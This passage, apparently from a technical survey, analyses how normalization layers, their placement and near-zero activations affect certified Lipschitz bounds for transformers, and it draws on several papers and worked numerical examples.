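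These functions remove normalization's worst case, but they can be steeper than normalization on large ordinary activations. With α = 0.5 and unit gain, DyT multiplies a small change to a near-zero entry by 0.5, whatever the other entries are. RMSNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵ could multiply the same change by 316 in a tiny vector, but by only about 0.1 in a vector with an RMS of 10. DyT's α and γ are also learned without limits unless the designer imposes them, so its Lipschitz constant is known only once training ends.

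### Training without normalization under enforced limits

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can perform without normalization while keeping a Lipschitz bound that still holds after training. They removed LayerNorm and the separate normalization of queries and keys, then limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. One method, spectral normalization, scales down the whole matrix. Another, the spectral soft cap, mainly reduces stretching in the directions that the matrix stretches most. They combined these with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a limited norm, so a single step can't push a matrix far beyond its limit.

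They also changed the residual connection. With N layers, each one outputs (N − 1)/N times its input plus 1/N times the branch. If the branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the whole layer does too, so depth no longer increases the network's Lipschitz bound.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only on bounded inputs, so without normalization, something else must bound the vectors it receives. Newhouse and colleagues limit each token embedding to an RMS of 1, use the weight norms to calculate how large the activations can become at each layer, and calculate the Lipschitz bound from those sizes. They measure changes by the largest RMS change at any token.

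A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60 percent validation accuracy with a bound below 2. The larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 (soft cap) | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
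| LipsFormer design | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Same design as the first three, no limits | None | None | Training diverged |
| Baseline with normalization | None | None | 39.4% |

Only the first bound in the table could support a useful certificate, and the model with that bound is correct about half as often as the baseline. Matching the baseline required weight norms up to 16 and about four times as much training text, and the resulting bound was 10²⁶⁴. The worst-case constants of 60 ordinary normalization layers multiply to 10¹⁵⁰ when ε = 10⁻⁵. The two numbers cover different parts of a network, but they show that removing the division doesn't guarantee a small bound.

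Most of the 10²⁶⁴ probably comes from attention. A feed-forward sublayer with two matrices of norm 16 has a constant of at most about 256, so the twelve in GPT-2 small would contribute a factor of no more than 10²⁹. The attention bound also grows with the size of the activations, which can increase from layer to layer once the weight norms exceed 1.

The bound may be far above the model's actual sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This is good evidence that the limits keep activations small during training, where normalization would otherwise have helped, but one batch doesn't justify a smaller Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter bounding methods and larger models to future work.

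### Starting the guarantee after normalization

Ataei avoids retraining by certifying one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time. A head reads normalized token vectors, compares the current token with the others to set its attention weights, and adds a weighted combination of what it reads to the residual stream. The certificate bounds the head's output along one chosen direction when each normalized vector can move anywhere within a ball around its actual value. The calculation leaves out the LayerNorm before the head, so it doesn't involve ε or the vector's original size.

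The method describes the head with a convex optimization problem that tracks attention weights and token changes together. Ataei proves that the bound's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. The tests covered all 144 heads on five short prompts. The table gives the median error for one reading position, as a percentage of how far the output can actually move.

| Perturbation, relative to each normalized vector | Ataei's bound | CROWN | Optimized CROWN |
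|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 64% | 53% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 217% | 172% |

The better bound takes a median of 22 seconds per case, compared with a few hundredths of a second or less for CROWN. Attention scores in GPT-2 also respond so strongly to changes in the normalized vectors that the most accurate results hold only for perturbations below about 0.4 percent of a vector's length. Replacing a word usually changes its vector by much more.

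Such a certificate proves that, for one head, one prompt and one reading position, no combination of normalized vectors within the balls pushes the output past the bound in the chosen direction. It does not prove that a given change to the text keeps the normalized vectors inside the balls. It also does not cover how the other heads and feed-forward layers respond to the same change, or what later layers do with the head's altered output. Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work.

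A verifier can supply part of the missing proof for the first block. With unit gain, no bias and a negligible ε, the two-point bound implies that changing a centred vector by just under 0.1 percent of its length moves the normalized vector by at most 0.1 percent. The certificate then covers small changes to the embeddings. Because normalization is more sensitive near zero, the absolute size of the allowed change shrinks with the centred vector, and the certificate covers a smaller set of inputs.

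The division is even easier to handle when each token comes from a list of candidate words. For such lists, Ataei gives an efficient exact method for one head, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tokens. In the first block, the verifier can run LayerNorm on each candidate's embedding and list the exact results, so it doesn't need to bound the division. Like finding a norm floor by checking every case, this stops working after the first attention layer.

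### The frozen scale and the deployed model

Ataei's chosen direction can also represent a head's direct contribution to the margin between two possible next tokens. GPT-2 applies a final LayerNorm before computing these scores, so the contribution isn't linear in the head's output. Ataei makes it linear by freezing the final scale at its value on the original input. (The reported tests use the direction of the head's original output instead, which doesn't need this step.)

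In the real model, a change in the head's output can also change the final scale. Suppose the margin is 0.5, made up of 2 from the normalized vector and −1.5 from LayerNorm's bias. Now suppose the altered output makes the final vector longer in a direction that doesn't affect either score, and the actual scale grows by half. The frozen calculation still gives 0.5, but in the real model the normalized vector's contribution falls from 2 to 1.33, so the margin becomes −0.17 and the other token wins.

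This reversal can't happen if neither the RMSNorm nor the scores computed after it include a bias, because dividing both scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. In that case, a frozen scale can still give the wrong size for the margin, but not the wrong sign.

A verifier can also bound the error from freezing. Let x be the original vector, y the altered one and N the normalization with unit gain. The frozen layer outputs y/s(x), which differs from N(y) by

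(‖y‖/s(y))·|s(x) − s(y)|/s(x).

The first factor is at most √d, and the two scales differ by at most ‖x − y‖/√d, so the error is at most ‖x − y‖/s(x). The frozen layer's output changes by ‖x − y‖/s(x). Adding the two gives the anchored bound for the real layer, 2‖x − y‖/s(x), so correcting for the frozen scale at most doubles the bound at that layer.

The redesigned networks don't offer such a correction for existing models. If someone replaced LayerNorm with centring in a trained model, a vector with an RMS of 5 after centring would be five times longer than LayerNorm would have made it, and the later layers were never trained on vectors of that size. A certificate for LipShiFT or for a model by Newhouse and colleagues covers only that network, so an operator who wants the guarantee must deploy that network and accept its accuracy.

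## How pre-norm and post-norm placement change a certificate

A normalization layer's Lipschitz constant over all inputs is the same wherever the layer is placed. Placement does change which vector the layer divides and how much of the signal it divides, and this is the first point on which the four approaches to certification differ. The worst-case constant gives bounds far too large to use for both pre-norm and post-norm transformers. With a norm floor, the better placement depends on how high the floor is. Quadratic constraints can tighten the bound for a single pre-norm sublayer, where the normalized branch may oppose the residual stream, but not for a single post-norm sublayer. A guarantee that starts after the division covers everything a post-norm layer receives, but in a pre-norm network it doesn't cover the unnormalized stream, which bypasses the division.

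### The bound for one layer

Take two inputs to a transformer layer, and let δ be the largest RMS difference between them at any token. Let L, A and F be the Lipschitz constants of normalization, attention and the feed-forward network. In a pre-norm layer, the difference is at most Lδ after normalization and at most LAδ after attention. The residual connection adds the original difference, so the attention sublayer's output differs by at most (1 + LA)δ. The feed-forward sublayer works the same way with F in place of A, which gives the whole layer a constant of at most

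(1 + LA)(1 + LF).

In a post-norm layer, the residual connection comes before the division. Adding attention's output to its input gives a difference of at most (1 + A)δ, and normalization can multiply all of it by L. With the feed-forward sublayer included, the bound is

L²(1 + A)(1 + F).

Emadi proves that the bound for one attention sublayer is 1 + LA with pre-norm and L + LA with post-norm. The post-norm bound minus the pre-norm bound is therefore L − 1, whatever attention computes. Pre-norm has the smaller bound when L > 1, post-norm does when L < 1, and the two are equal when L = 1.

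The pre-norm and post-norm bounds hold on different sets of inputs. The RMS of a LayerNorm output is at most B, the largest absolute gain plus the largest absolute bias. In a pre-norm layer, attention receives LayerNorm outputs, so the bound holds for every input. In a post-norm layer, attention receives the incoming state directly, so the bound holds only if that state is the output of a normalization layer, as it is from the second layer on.

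The limit B matters because A depends on it. Emadi bounds A by

‖W_O‖ · Σ (‖W_V‖ + 2dB²·‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖·‖W_V‖ / √d_h),

where the sum runs over the attention heads, d_h is the width of a head, and the four matrices produce the queries, keys, values and final output. The term ‖W_V‖ covers changes in the values that attention averages. The other term covers changes in the attention weights. It grows with B² because larger tokens make the scores more sensitive, and the changed weights then multiply larger values.

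A verifier can shrink that term by using the actual attention weights. Emadi shows that the term can be multiplied by 4q(1 − q), where q is the combined weight of the group of tokens whose total comes closest to one half. If one token takes 90 percent of the attention, the factor is 0.36. In Emadi's pre-norm training runs, however, the median factor stayed at or above 0.995 at every layer and checkpoint he sampled, even as attention became more concentrated. A bound over many inputs must replace the factor with 1, but this loosens the bound very little for at least half of the sampled cases.

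None of these formulas depends on the length of the text, because they measure a change by its size at the worst-affected token. Castin and colleagues instead measure the combined change over all n tokens, and their bound for attention on inputs of limited size grows as √n. They observed growth of about n^¼ on real text but also constructed inputs that reach √n. Converting a bound from the worst-token measure to the combined one multiplies it by at most √n, which is 32 for 1,024 tokens. A verifier applies this factor once for the whole network, not at every layer.

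In *Spectral-Guided Diffusion*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Sharma (2026) use the same pre-norm product to estimate which layers of a diffusion model can reuse results from an earlier pass. A diffusion model generates its output by refining it over many passes. They state that the calculation is not a certificate.

### Twelve layers with and without a floor

Suppose a transformer has 12 layers, every sublayer has a constant of 1, every gain is 1, and ε = 10⁻⁵. Without a norm floor, L is about 316. A pre-norm layer has a bound of (1 + L)², about 100,600, and a post-norm layer has a bound of 4L², or 400,000. The table gives the bounds for all 12 layers, excluding the final normalization in a pre-norm model.

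| Norm floor (RMS) | L | Pre-norm bound | Post-norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 316 | 1.1 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁷ |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16,800 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Without a floor, the pre-norm bound is about 15 million times smaller than the post-norm bound, but both are too large for a verifier to use. A floor of 1 reduces both by more than 50 orders of magnitude and makes them equal. Placement affects a usable certificate only when the floor is above 1. As the floor rises further, the pre-norm bound falls towards 1 but can't go below it, because the residual connection always passes on the original difference. The post-norm bound can, in theory, fall below 1.

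The last entry in the table is not realistic, however. From the second layer on, the state entering a post-norm sublayer has an RMS of at most 1. If the sublayer maps zero to zero and has a constant of 1, its output also has an RMS of at most 1, so the RMS of their sum is at most 2. A floor of 2 would require the sublayer to always return its input unchanged, and the network would do nothing. More generally, if the sublayer constant is A, the sum has an RMS of at most 1 + A, so L is at least about 1/(1 + A) and the post-norm factor L(1 + A) can't fall noticeably below 1. A large constant bias in the sublayer could raise the RMS of the sum to 10, but the normalized vectors would then be nearly identical for all inputs. A bound of 10⁻¹⁷ would be correct, but the network would have lost almost all information about the text.

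The pre-norm entry is attainable, and a verifier can even prove it from the size of the embeddings. With the same assumptions, each of the 24 sublayers shortens the residual stream by at most 1 in RMS. If every token starts with an RMS of at least 33, the floor is 33 at the first normalization layer, 32 at the next, and 10 at the last. The bound for the 12 layers is then

(34/33) × (33/32) × … × (11/10) = 3.4.

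The normalization before each sublayer limits that sublayer's output without any assumption about the residual stream, so this argument isn't circular.

Placement also matters without a floor if the sublayers have small constants. In pre-norm, the sublayer's constant A multiplies L, so a small A can offset a large L. If A is 0.001 for every sublayer, the pre-norm bound is (1 + 0.316)²⁴, or about 730. The post-norm bound is still about 10⁶⁰, because the division also applies to the residual term, which doesn't shrink with A.

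Setting A to 1 is optimistic for both designs. For a model of width 768 with 12 heads of width 64, like GPT-2 small, whose attention matrices all have norm 1, Emadi's formula gives A = 12 × (1 + 192) = 2,316. If the feed-forward constant stays at 1, the 12-layer bounds without a floor become about 10¹⁰⁰ for pre-norm and 10¹⁰⁴ for post-norm. With a floor of 1, both are about 10⁴⁴. The attention bound is then the main obstacle, and moving the normalization layer can't fix it.

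### Where small vectors come from

In a pre-norm model, the first normalization layer receives raw embeddings, and nothing in the architecture keeps them large. Emadi's models, which follow the design of GPT-2, start training with embedding entries drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding a token embedding to a position embedding initialized the same way gives a typical RMS of 0.028. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the first layer multiplies a small change perpendicular to such a vector by about 35. Training changes these sizes, so checking every case in a finished model with 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions requires computing 51 million sums of token and position embeddings.

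At later layers, small vectors come from cancellation. Suppose the residual stream holds a vector x with an RMS of 1, and the next sublayer outputs −N(x), where N is RMSNorm with unit gain. The sum is almost zero. If x instead has an RMS of 1.001, the sum has an RMS of 0.001 and points the same way as x. If x has an RMS of 0.999, the sum has the same size but points the opposite way. The next normalization layer enlarges both sums to an RMS of about 0.3, so a difference of 0.002 in the stream becomes a difference of 0.6 in the next sublayer's input, an amplification of about 300. The worst-case constant therefore describes behavior that can occur in a pre-norm network even when all its embeddings are large.

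The maximum size of a sublayer's output limits how much of the stream it can cancel. For attention, this limit is much smaller than the Lipschitz constant, because each head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, and an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. In the GPT-2-sized example, attention can change the stream by at most 12 in RMS, although its Lipschitz bound is 2,316. A vector with an RMS of 50 can't vanish after one such sublayer, but it could after five, so the verifier has to add up the limits for all the sublayers in between.

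A post-norm network rescales its state after every sublayer, which stops such losses from building up. But the rescaling also keeps the RMS of the incoming vector at about 1 at every depth, so a single sublayer output of RMS 1 in the opposite direction is enough to cancel it just before the next division. The 12-layer example allows this, because the sublayer −x has a constant of exactly 1.

The incoming vector can also be small if the previous division received a vector far below √ε. LayerNorm's bias can cancel the normalized vector too, since a bias of −N(z) sends the input z to zero, but RMSNorm usually has no bias. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, a sublayer can make the vector being divided small by cancelling only the differences between entries.

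### What attention gains from normalization

These costs buy something that a certificate needs. A small case shows why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Take three tokens with one entry each, equal to 0, t and −t, and let the queries, keys and values equal the tokens themselves. The first token's scores are all 0, so it gives each token a weight of one third and its output is 0. Now increase the first token slightly. Its score for t rises and its score for −t falls, each at a rate of t, and the weights shift towards t. The output rises at a rate of

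(2t² + 1)/3.

For t = 1 this is 1, for t = 10 it is 67, and for t = 100 it is 6,667.

With pre-norm, RMSNorm first shrinks the large tokens to about 1 and −1, so the slope of attention is 1 for any t. Normalization multiplies changes in the first token by 316 because that token is at zero, and the residual connection adds 1, so the slope of the whole sublayer is 317. With post-norm, attention receives the original tokens, and normalization comes too late to limit the effect of the large ones. It also amplifies changes when the sum of the first token and its attention output is near zero. For t = 10, this sum is zero and has a slope of 68, which normalization multiplies by 316, giving 21,500. For t = 100, the result is 2.1 million.

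If a pre-norm model had no normalization and its residual stream had an RMS of 10, the part of Emadi's attention bound that comes from changing weights would be 100 times larger than for normalized vectors. The bound would also lose the factor of 1/10 that normalization contributes at that RMS. Normalization therefore makes the certified bound much smaller when activations are large.

Castin and colleagues note that attention receives normalized vectors under both placements. In post-norm, this is because the previous layer ended with a normalization, so the reason doesn't apply to the first layer. To bound RMSNorm followed by attention, they suggest absorbing the gain into the attention matrices, then applying their attention bound to vectors on the unit sphere. This doesn't cover the step that moves a vector onto the sphere, so a certificate still needs the factor L.

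In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compute a Lipschitz-type constant for attention that is finite on bounded inputs and infinite otherwise. They find that it is infinite for a post-norm block over all inputs, and they assign the same value to GPT-1, which is post-norm. The three-token example agrees with their result for a single block. But only GPT-1's first block can receive vectors that no normalization layer has rescaled, and those vectors come from a finite list because the vocabulary and the number of positions are finite. A verifier can therefore read the largest embedding from the model's files and get a finite bound that holds for every text.

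A probabilistic version of the same exception appears in *Measure Neural Mappings* (Baptista, Calvello and colleagues, 2026), which treats a transformer's input vectors as draws from a probability distribution and studies whether the distribution of the outputs converges as the number of draws grows. For pre-norm networks, the paper requires only the mild condition that the average of a certain power of the vectors' length is finite. For post-norm networks whose first block uses self-attention, it also requires the input distribution to have thin tails. If that distribution is normal, the conditions limit how large the query and key matrices can be. No such conditions are needed from the second block on, because LayerNorm has confined every vector to a ball whose radius doesn't depend on the sample.

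Baptista and colleagues bound an expected error, so very large first-layer inputs are acceptable if they are rare enough. A certificate that covers every input can't rely on rarity, so it needs a hard limit on the first layer's input. Normalizing the embeddings before the first block, as the standard models of Shi and colleagues do, supplies this limit but adds one more factor of L to the certificate.

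### The identity term and what it guarantees

The two placements also lead to different Jacobians for the whole network. Write J₁ and J₂ for the Jacobians of two successive pre-norm branches, each including its normalization, and I for the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of both sublayers together is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

The first term carries a change through both sublayers untouched, and Emadi shows that this term remains at any depth. For post-norm, let D₁ and D₂ be the Jacobians of the two normalization layers, and A₁ and A₂ those of the sublayers without them. Then

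D₂(I + A₂)D₁(I + A₁) = D₂D₁ + D₂A₂D₁ + D₂D₁A₁ + D₂A₂D₁A₁.

Every term contains every normalization Jacobian, so no part of a change gets past the division.

Emadi stresses that neither expansion bounds the whole product. In pre-norm, the other terms can cancel the identity term. His example is a scalar chain whose steps alternately add and subtract a times the current value. With a = 0.5, the derivative over 24 steps is 0.75¹², or about 0.03, even though the expansion contains a 1. In post-norm, his condition for a product of normalization Jacobians to shrink with depth controls only the term that contains no sublayer Jacobians.

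The identity term helps training because it gives the gradient a direct route to the early layers, but it also increases a certificate's upper bound on total sensitivity. To bring that bound below 1, a verifier has to use the direction of each branch's output as well as its size.

Shu and colleagues state that a pre-norm block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its branches are dissipative, which usually means that a branch's output change always points against the input change. This condition isn't enough without a limit on the branch's strength. For example, the branch −N(x) is dissipative on any bounded set of inputs, yet x − N(x) is almost as steep near zero as N itself. They also apply the result to GPT-2, whose training does nothing to make its branches dissipative. Their bound of 1 therefore describes an idealized block, and a verifier can't apply it to the released model.

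Experiments show that placement affects training. Emadi trained pre-norm and post-norm models with 774 million parameters and 36 layers for only 2,000 updates, using three random seeds for each design. All three pre-norm models ended with a loss of about 4.51. One post-norm model reached 4.98, while the other two stalled near 7.67. In the stalled models, the gradients for the first 34 blocks were at most 7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.04 in the last block. Post-norm also produced about four times as many sudden jumps in the gradient as pre-norm.

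Shu and colleagues report a similar gap after longer training. They trained two models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The pre-norm model averaged 47.6 percent over 13 benchmarks, and the post-norm model averaged 34.9 percent. They attribute the difference to the infinite constant of the post-norm block. That explanation is doubtful because the constant is infinite for every post-norm model of this kind, at every depth, including GPT-1, which trained successfully.

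These results are good reason to prefer pre-norm, but they are little help in determining certified bounds. The gradients measure how the loss on training text responds to the weights, while a certificate concerns how the output responds to the input, including inputs that never occurred in training.

### Normalizing both sides of a sublayer

Peri-LN, the hybrid with two normalizations per sublayer, applies the second before the residual connection. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* lists Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use it. The paper's main result bounds the size of the residual stream. Each normalized output has an RMS of at most the largest gain plus the largest bias, so after D layers the average absolute entry can exceed the RMS of the input by at most 2D times that sum. With unit gain and no bias, 12 layers can add at most 24.

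For pre-norm, the paper proves that the optimal solution to the training problem can be arbitrarily large. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, it gives a bound on the stream that grows exponentially with depth. Once the weights of a pre-norm model are fixed, however, its stream also grows by a limited amount per sublayer, because each sublayer reads a normalized vector and so has bounded output. A verifier can read this limit directly from the gains and biases in Peri-LN, but must compute it from the attention and feed-forward weights in pre-norm.

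In Peri-LN, the cap on each sublayer's output limits how much the stream can shrink as well as how much it can grow. With unit gain and no bias, a sublayer can reduce the stream's RMS by at most 1, whatever its weights are. If the embeddings have an RMS of at least 33, the stream's RMS is therefore at least 10 at the input to the last of 24 sublayers. This guarantee doesn't require the assumption about sublayer constants that the pre-norm argument needed. The paper leaves ε out of its analysis, but the cap still holds because a positive ε only makes the normalized vectors shorter.

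The extra division brings its own sensitivity. If L_in and L_out are the constants of the two normalization layers, the bound for an attention sublayer is

1 + L_out·A·L_in.

With A = 1 and no floors, the Peri-LN bound is about 100,000 per sublayer and 10¹²⁰ for 12 layers, which is worse than the bound for either pre-norm or post-norm. Large embeddings reduce L_in but not L_out. In the example with floors from 33 down to 10, the pre-norm bound was 3.4, but the Peri-LN bound is about 10²⁹ unless the verifier also finds a floor for the sublayer outputs.

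Such a floor is hard to get because Peri-LN normalizes a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. A near-zero output is harmless in a pre-norm network, but Peri-LN's output normalization can amplify it. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two tokens whose value vectors are v and −v, with an RMS of 1, so its output is zero. If the weights shift to 50.5 and 49.5 percent, the output becomes 0.01v. When no other head contributes, normalization with ε = 10⁻⁵ turns this into 0.95v, which is almost full size. Neither large embeddings nor a large residual stream would prevent this jump.

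## How close to zero trained models operate

All the large amplifications in the earlier examples require a vector close to zero. The approaches to certification also disagree about how to treat such vectors. A verifier who relies on a norm floor assumes that the model never produces them. If the model does produce them, the floor is false, and if the model depends on them, building in a floor could damage it.

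"Close to zero" here means that a vector's RMS is small compared with √ε, which is 0.0032 for ε = 10⁻⁵. A vector whose RMS equals √ε gets 71 percent of the worst-case amplification, and a vector with ten times that RMS gets 10 percent.

### A network built to work near zero

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives explicit weights for a transformer that computes parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit reverses the answer, but attention averages over all n tokens, so one bit moves the average by only about 1/n.

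Their network has two layers. The first averages the tokens to get the fraction of ones, k/n, and then marks the token at position k. In the second layer, one attention head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between the two heads is positive when k is odd and negative when k is even. Without normalization and with an even number of tokens, the network's output is

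z = ±2·tanh(c)/n²,

where c is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The sign is always right, and the network classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly. But z is tiny. With c = 1 and n = 124 it is about 0.0001, so the network gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.500025.

LayerNorm can make a network confident even when its output z is close to zero. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that arranges the output as (z, −z, 0, …, 0) and then normalizes it. The mean is zero, and r is |z|·√(2/d). With ε = 0, the first entry becomes √(d/2) or −√(d/2), however small z is. At a width of 16 and z = 0.0001, r is 0.000035 and the first output is 2.83. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the denominator is 0.0032 and the first output is 0.03. If the network turns these numbers directly into probabilities, the correct answer gets 0.94 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

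A larger final weight can compensate for ε at any fixed string length. But z shrinks as 1/n², so longer strings require a larger weight.

Chiang and Cholak measured the effect on 1,000 random strings of each length, using cross-entropy, which is 0 bits for a confident correct answer and 1 bit for a coin toss. Without LayerNorm, cross-entropy quickly rose towards 1 bit as the strings got longer. With LayerNorm and a positive ε, it was lower but still rose towards 1 bit. With ε = 0, cross-entropy didn't depend on length, and they prove that a designer can make it as small as desired.

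This network depends on the region near zero, but its designers chose the weights by hand. When they trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, a width of 16 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the models failed to learn parity, as did models with many other settings. The hand-built solution is also hard to reach by gradual adjustment, because its cross-entropy oscillates rapidly as the weight that computes k/n moves away from its correct value.

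Other tasks don't need small vectors. Chiang and Cholak's network for reporting the first bit of a string multiplies its attention scores by log n, which keeps enough attention on that bit in long strings. The vector that supplies the answer then has an RMS of at least 0.4 before its final normalization, and the network gives its answer high probability at every length with an ordinary ε.

### Why sensitive functions need small denominators or large weights

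Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, extended the argument from one network to all transformers of a standard kind. For a yes-or-no function, the sensitivity at a string is the number of bits whose flip changes the answer. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n. (For numerical outputs, they add up the squared changes and divide by four.)

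They call 1/s(x) the normalization factor. In each layer they take the largest value of 1 + 1/s(x) over all tokens, and the product of these values over the layers is the blowup. The added 1 is a technical convenience. For a function f with average sensitivity A(f) and a transformer with H attention heads, they prove that

C · (average of blowup²) ≥ A(f)/√(n log n) − H/n.

The average is over all strings of length n, and C depends on the sizes of the weights and embeddings. C grows exponentially with the query and key weights after the first layer.

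For parity, A(f) is n, so the right side grows roughly as √(n/log n). As strings get longer, either the weights must grow or some denominators must shrink because, as in the hand-built network, attention reduces the influence of one bit to about 1/n and something has to enlarge it again.

| Function of the bits | Average sensitivity | Growth in blowup that the theory requires for fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
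| Parity | n | At least about n^¼ on average |
| Majority | About √n | None on average, but about n^¼ near evenly balanced strings |
| First bit | 1 | None |
| Mean | 1/n | None |

The entries for parity and majority ignore logarithmic factors. The majority entry comes from a more local version of the theorem. For nearly every string, if there are many bits that would each change the answer when flipped alone, the blowup must be large at that string or at strings one bit away. A network that computes majorities may therefore need small denominators only near strings with almost equal numbers of zeros and ones.

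The inequality is weak for a particular network. Going from 100 bits to 10,000 raises the parity bound only from 4.7 to 33. With two normalization layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, the squared blowup can reach 10¹⁰, so even with C = 1 the inequality allows a network to compute parity on strings of more than 10²¹ bits. The theorem therefore describes a trend with string length, but a verifier can't use it to show that a given network has vectors below √ε.

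Hahn and Rofin also explain that training rarely finds such solutions because only a very narrow range of weights produces them. If a network relies on a near-zero vector, a random change to the bias just before the normalization usually moves the vector away from zero, and the normalization then amplifies it much less. They prove that when the width is more than 12 times the number of layers, even tiny random changes to the weights cause large errors in computing parity on long enough strings.

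### Blowup in trained networks

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on parity, majority, first bit and mean. They used input lengths from 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length, and discarded runs that failed to learn the function. For parity, the error caused by small random changes to the weights rose by about 0.05 with each additional bit. For majority it rose by 0.002, and for first bit and mean it hardly changed.

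In another set of runs, they varied the learning rate and the weight decay. For every function, models with smaller weights had a larger blowup, and the logarithm of the blowup traded off against the overall size of the weights. For parity, the trade-off depended on length, as the theory predicts. Parity looked like the other functions at 5 bits, but at 10, 15 and 20 bits a parity network with the same weight size needed a larger blowup. For the other functions, the trade-off did not visibly depend on length.

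They also followed 39 successful parity runs at 25 bits. The loss stayed high and then fell suddenly. At the same moment, the blowup made a small, sharp jump, and the network became much more sensitive to changes in its weights. Weight decay then kept shrinking the weights, and the blowup grew exponentially for the rest of training.

The jump fits the idea that the network had started to use small denominators. Weight decay is a simpler explanation for the later growth. If it halves the weights that produce a vector, the vector halves and the normalization factor doubles, so the output stays the same as long as the vector is well above √ε. Consistent with this, the later growth had little effect on the network's sensitivity to weight changes. A large blowup alone is therefore weak evidence that a network needs the region near zero. It still matters for a norm floor, because a floor that held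 when the network learned its task can fail later in training without visibly changing the outputs.

Hahn and Rofin report the product of the normalization factors, but a verifier would need the smallest RMS at each layer, which can't be recovered from the product. Their networks are also small encoders that read whole strings at once, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the results apply to language models, in which each token attends only to earlier ones. The difficulty also disappears when a network writes out intermediate steps. If it computes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends on only a few bits. In their experiment with this method, sensitivity to weight changes stayed low even at lengths of around 300. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect small denominators when a language model works through such a problem in writing.

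### Tokens that training never reached

For large language models, the clearest evidence concerns token embeddings, which usually go directly into the first normalization layer of a pre-norm model. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched the embedding tables of 291 openly available model repositories for embeddings with a Euclidean length below 10⁻⁶. They counted only tokens that real text can produce, which they checked by converting each token to text and back.

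| Type of model | Input and output embeddings | Repositories with near-zero tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Separate | 47 of 152 |
| Gated and hybrid models | Separate | 20 of 38 |
| All types | Shared | 0 of 101 |

Llama-3.1-8B, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have tokens with near-zero embeddings, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B don't. At a width of 4,096, an embedding of length 10⁻⁶ has an RMS of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, about 200,000 times smaller than √ε for ε = 10⁻⁵. A normalization layer applied to one of these embeddings has almost exactly its worst-case sensitivity.

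Weight decay causes this. Each training step multiplies a token's input embedding by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, and only updates from the token's appearances in the training text counteract the shrinkage. If a token never appears, a million steps can shrink its embedding to a length of 10⁻¹², or to 10⁻³⁵ at a higher learning rate. Sharing one table between the input and output embeddings prevents this because the output side of the model adjusts every token's vector at every step.

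Liu and colleagues checked this explanation on OLMoE, whose training data is public. None of its 251 near-zero tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million training tokens. All but one of their embeddings had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², about what the decay formula predicts. Their small size is an accident of training and doesn't improve the models.

Near-zero tokens are also easy to miss. Liu and colleagues sampled 8,000 documents from each of 15 text collections and found none in the English web text, code or mathematics. When they continued training the 4-billion-parameter model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu, they found 62 near-zero tokens. These made up only 32 in every million tokens of the text but appeared in 22.5 percent of the training batches. A verifier who had measured the smallest activation on English text would have reported a minimum that activations on Telugu text could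 fall below.

The audit also leaves out less extreme cases, because it counts only embeddings shorter than 0.000001. At a width of 4,096 and ε = 10⁻⁵, any embedding shorter than 0.2 has an RMS below √ε. Models with shared tables could still have embeddings between these two limits.

### What happens after the first layer

In a transformer, a near-zero token vector usually grows to normal size before the next normalization layer, because attention adds information from earlier tokens, whose vectors have normal size. Liu and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by shrinking the embedding of one token in the middle of a sentence from a length of 1 to 10⁻³⁰. The largest entry of the loss gradient with respect to that embedding stayed between 56 and 98.

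The exception is the first token of a text that has no special start marker. It can attend only to itself, so attention adds nothing of normal size. Each layer multiplies the tiny vector by some factor until its size reaches √ε. A smaller embedding needs more amplification to reach that size, and the gradient grows in inverse proportion to the embedding's length.

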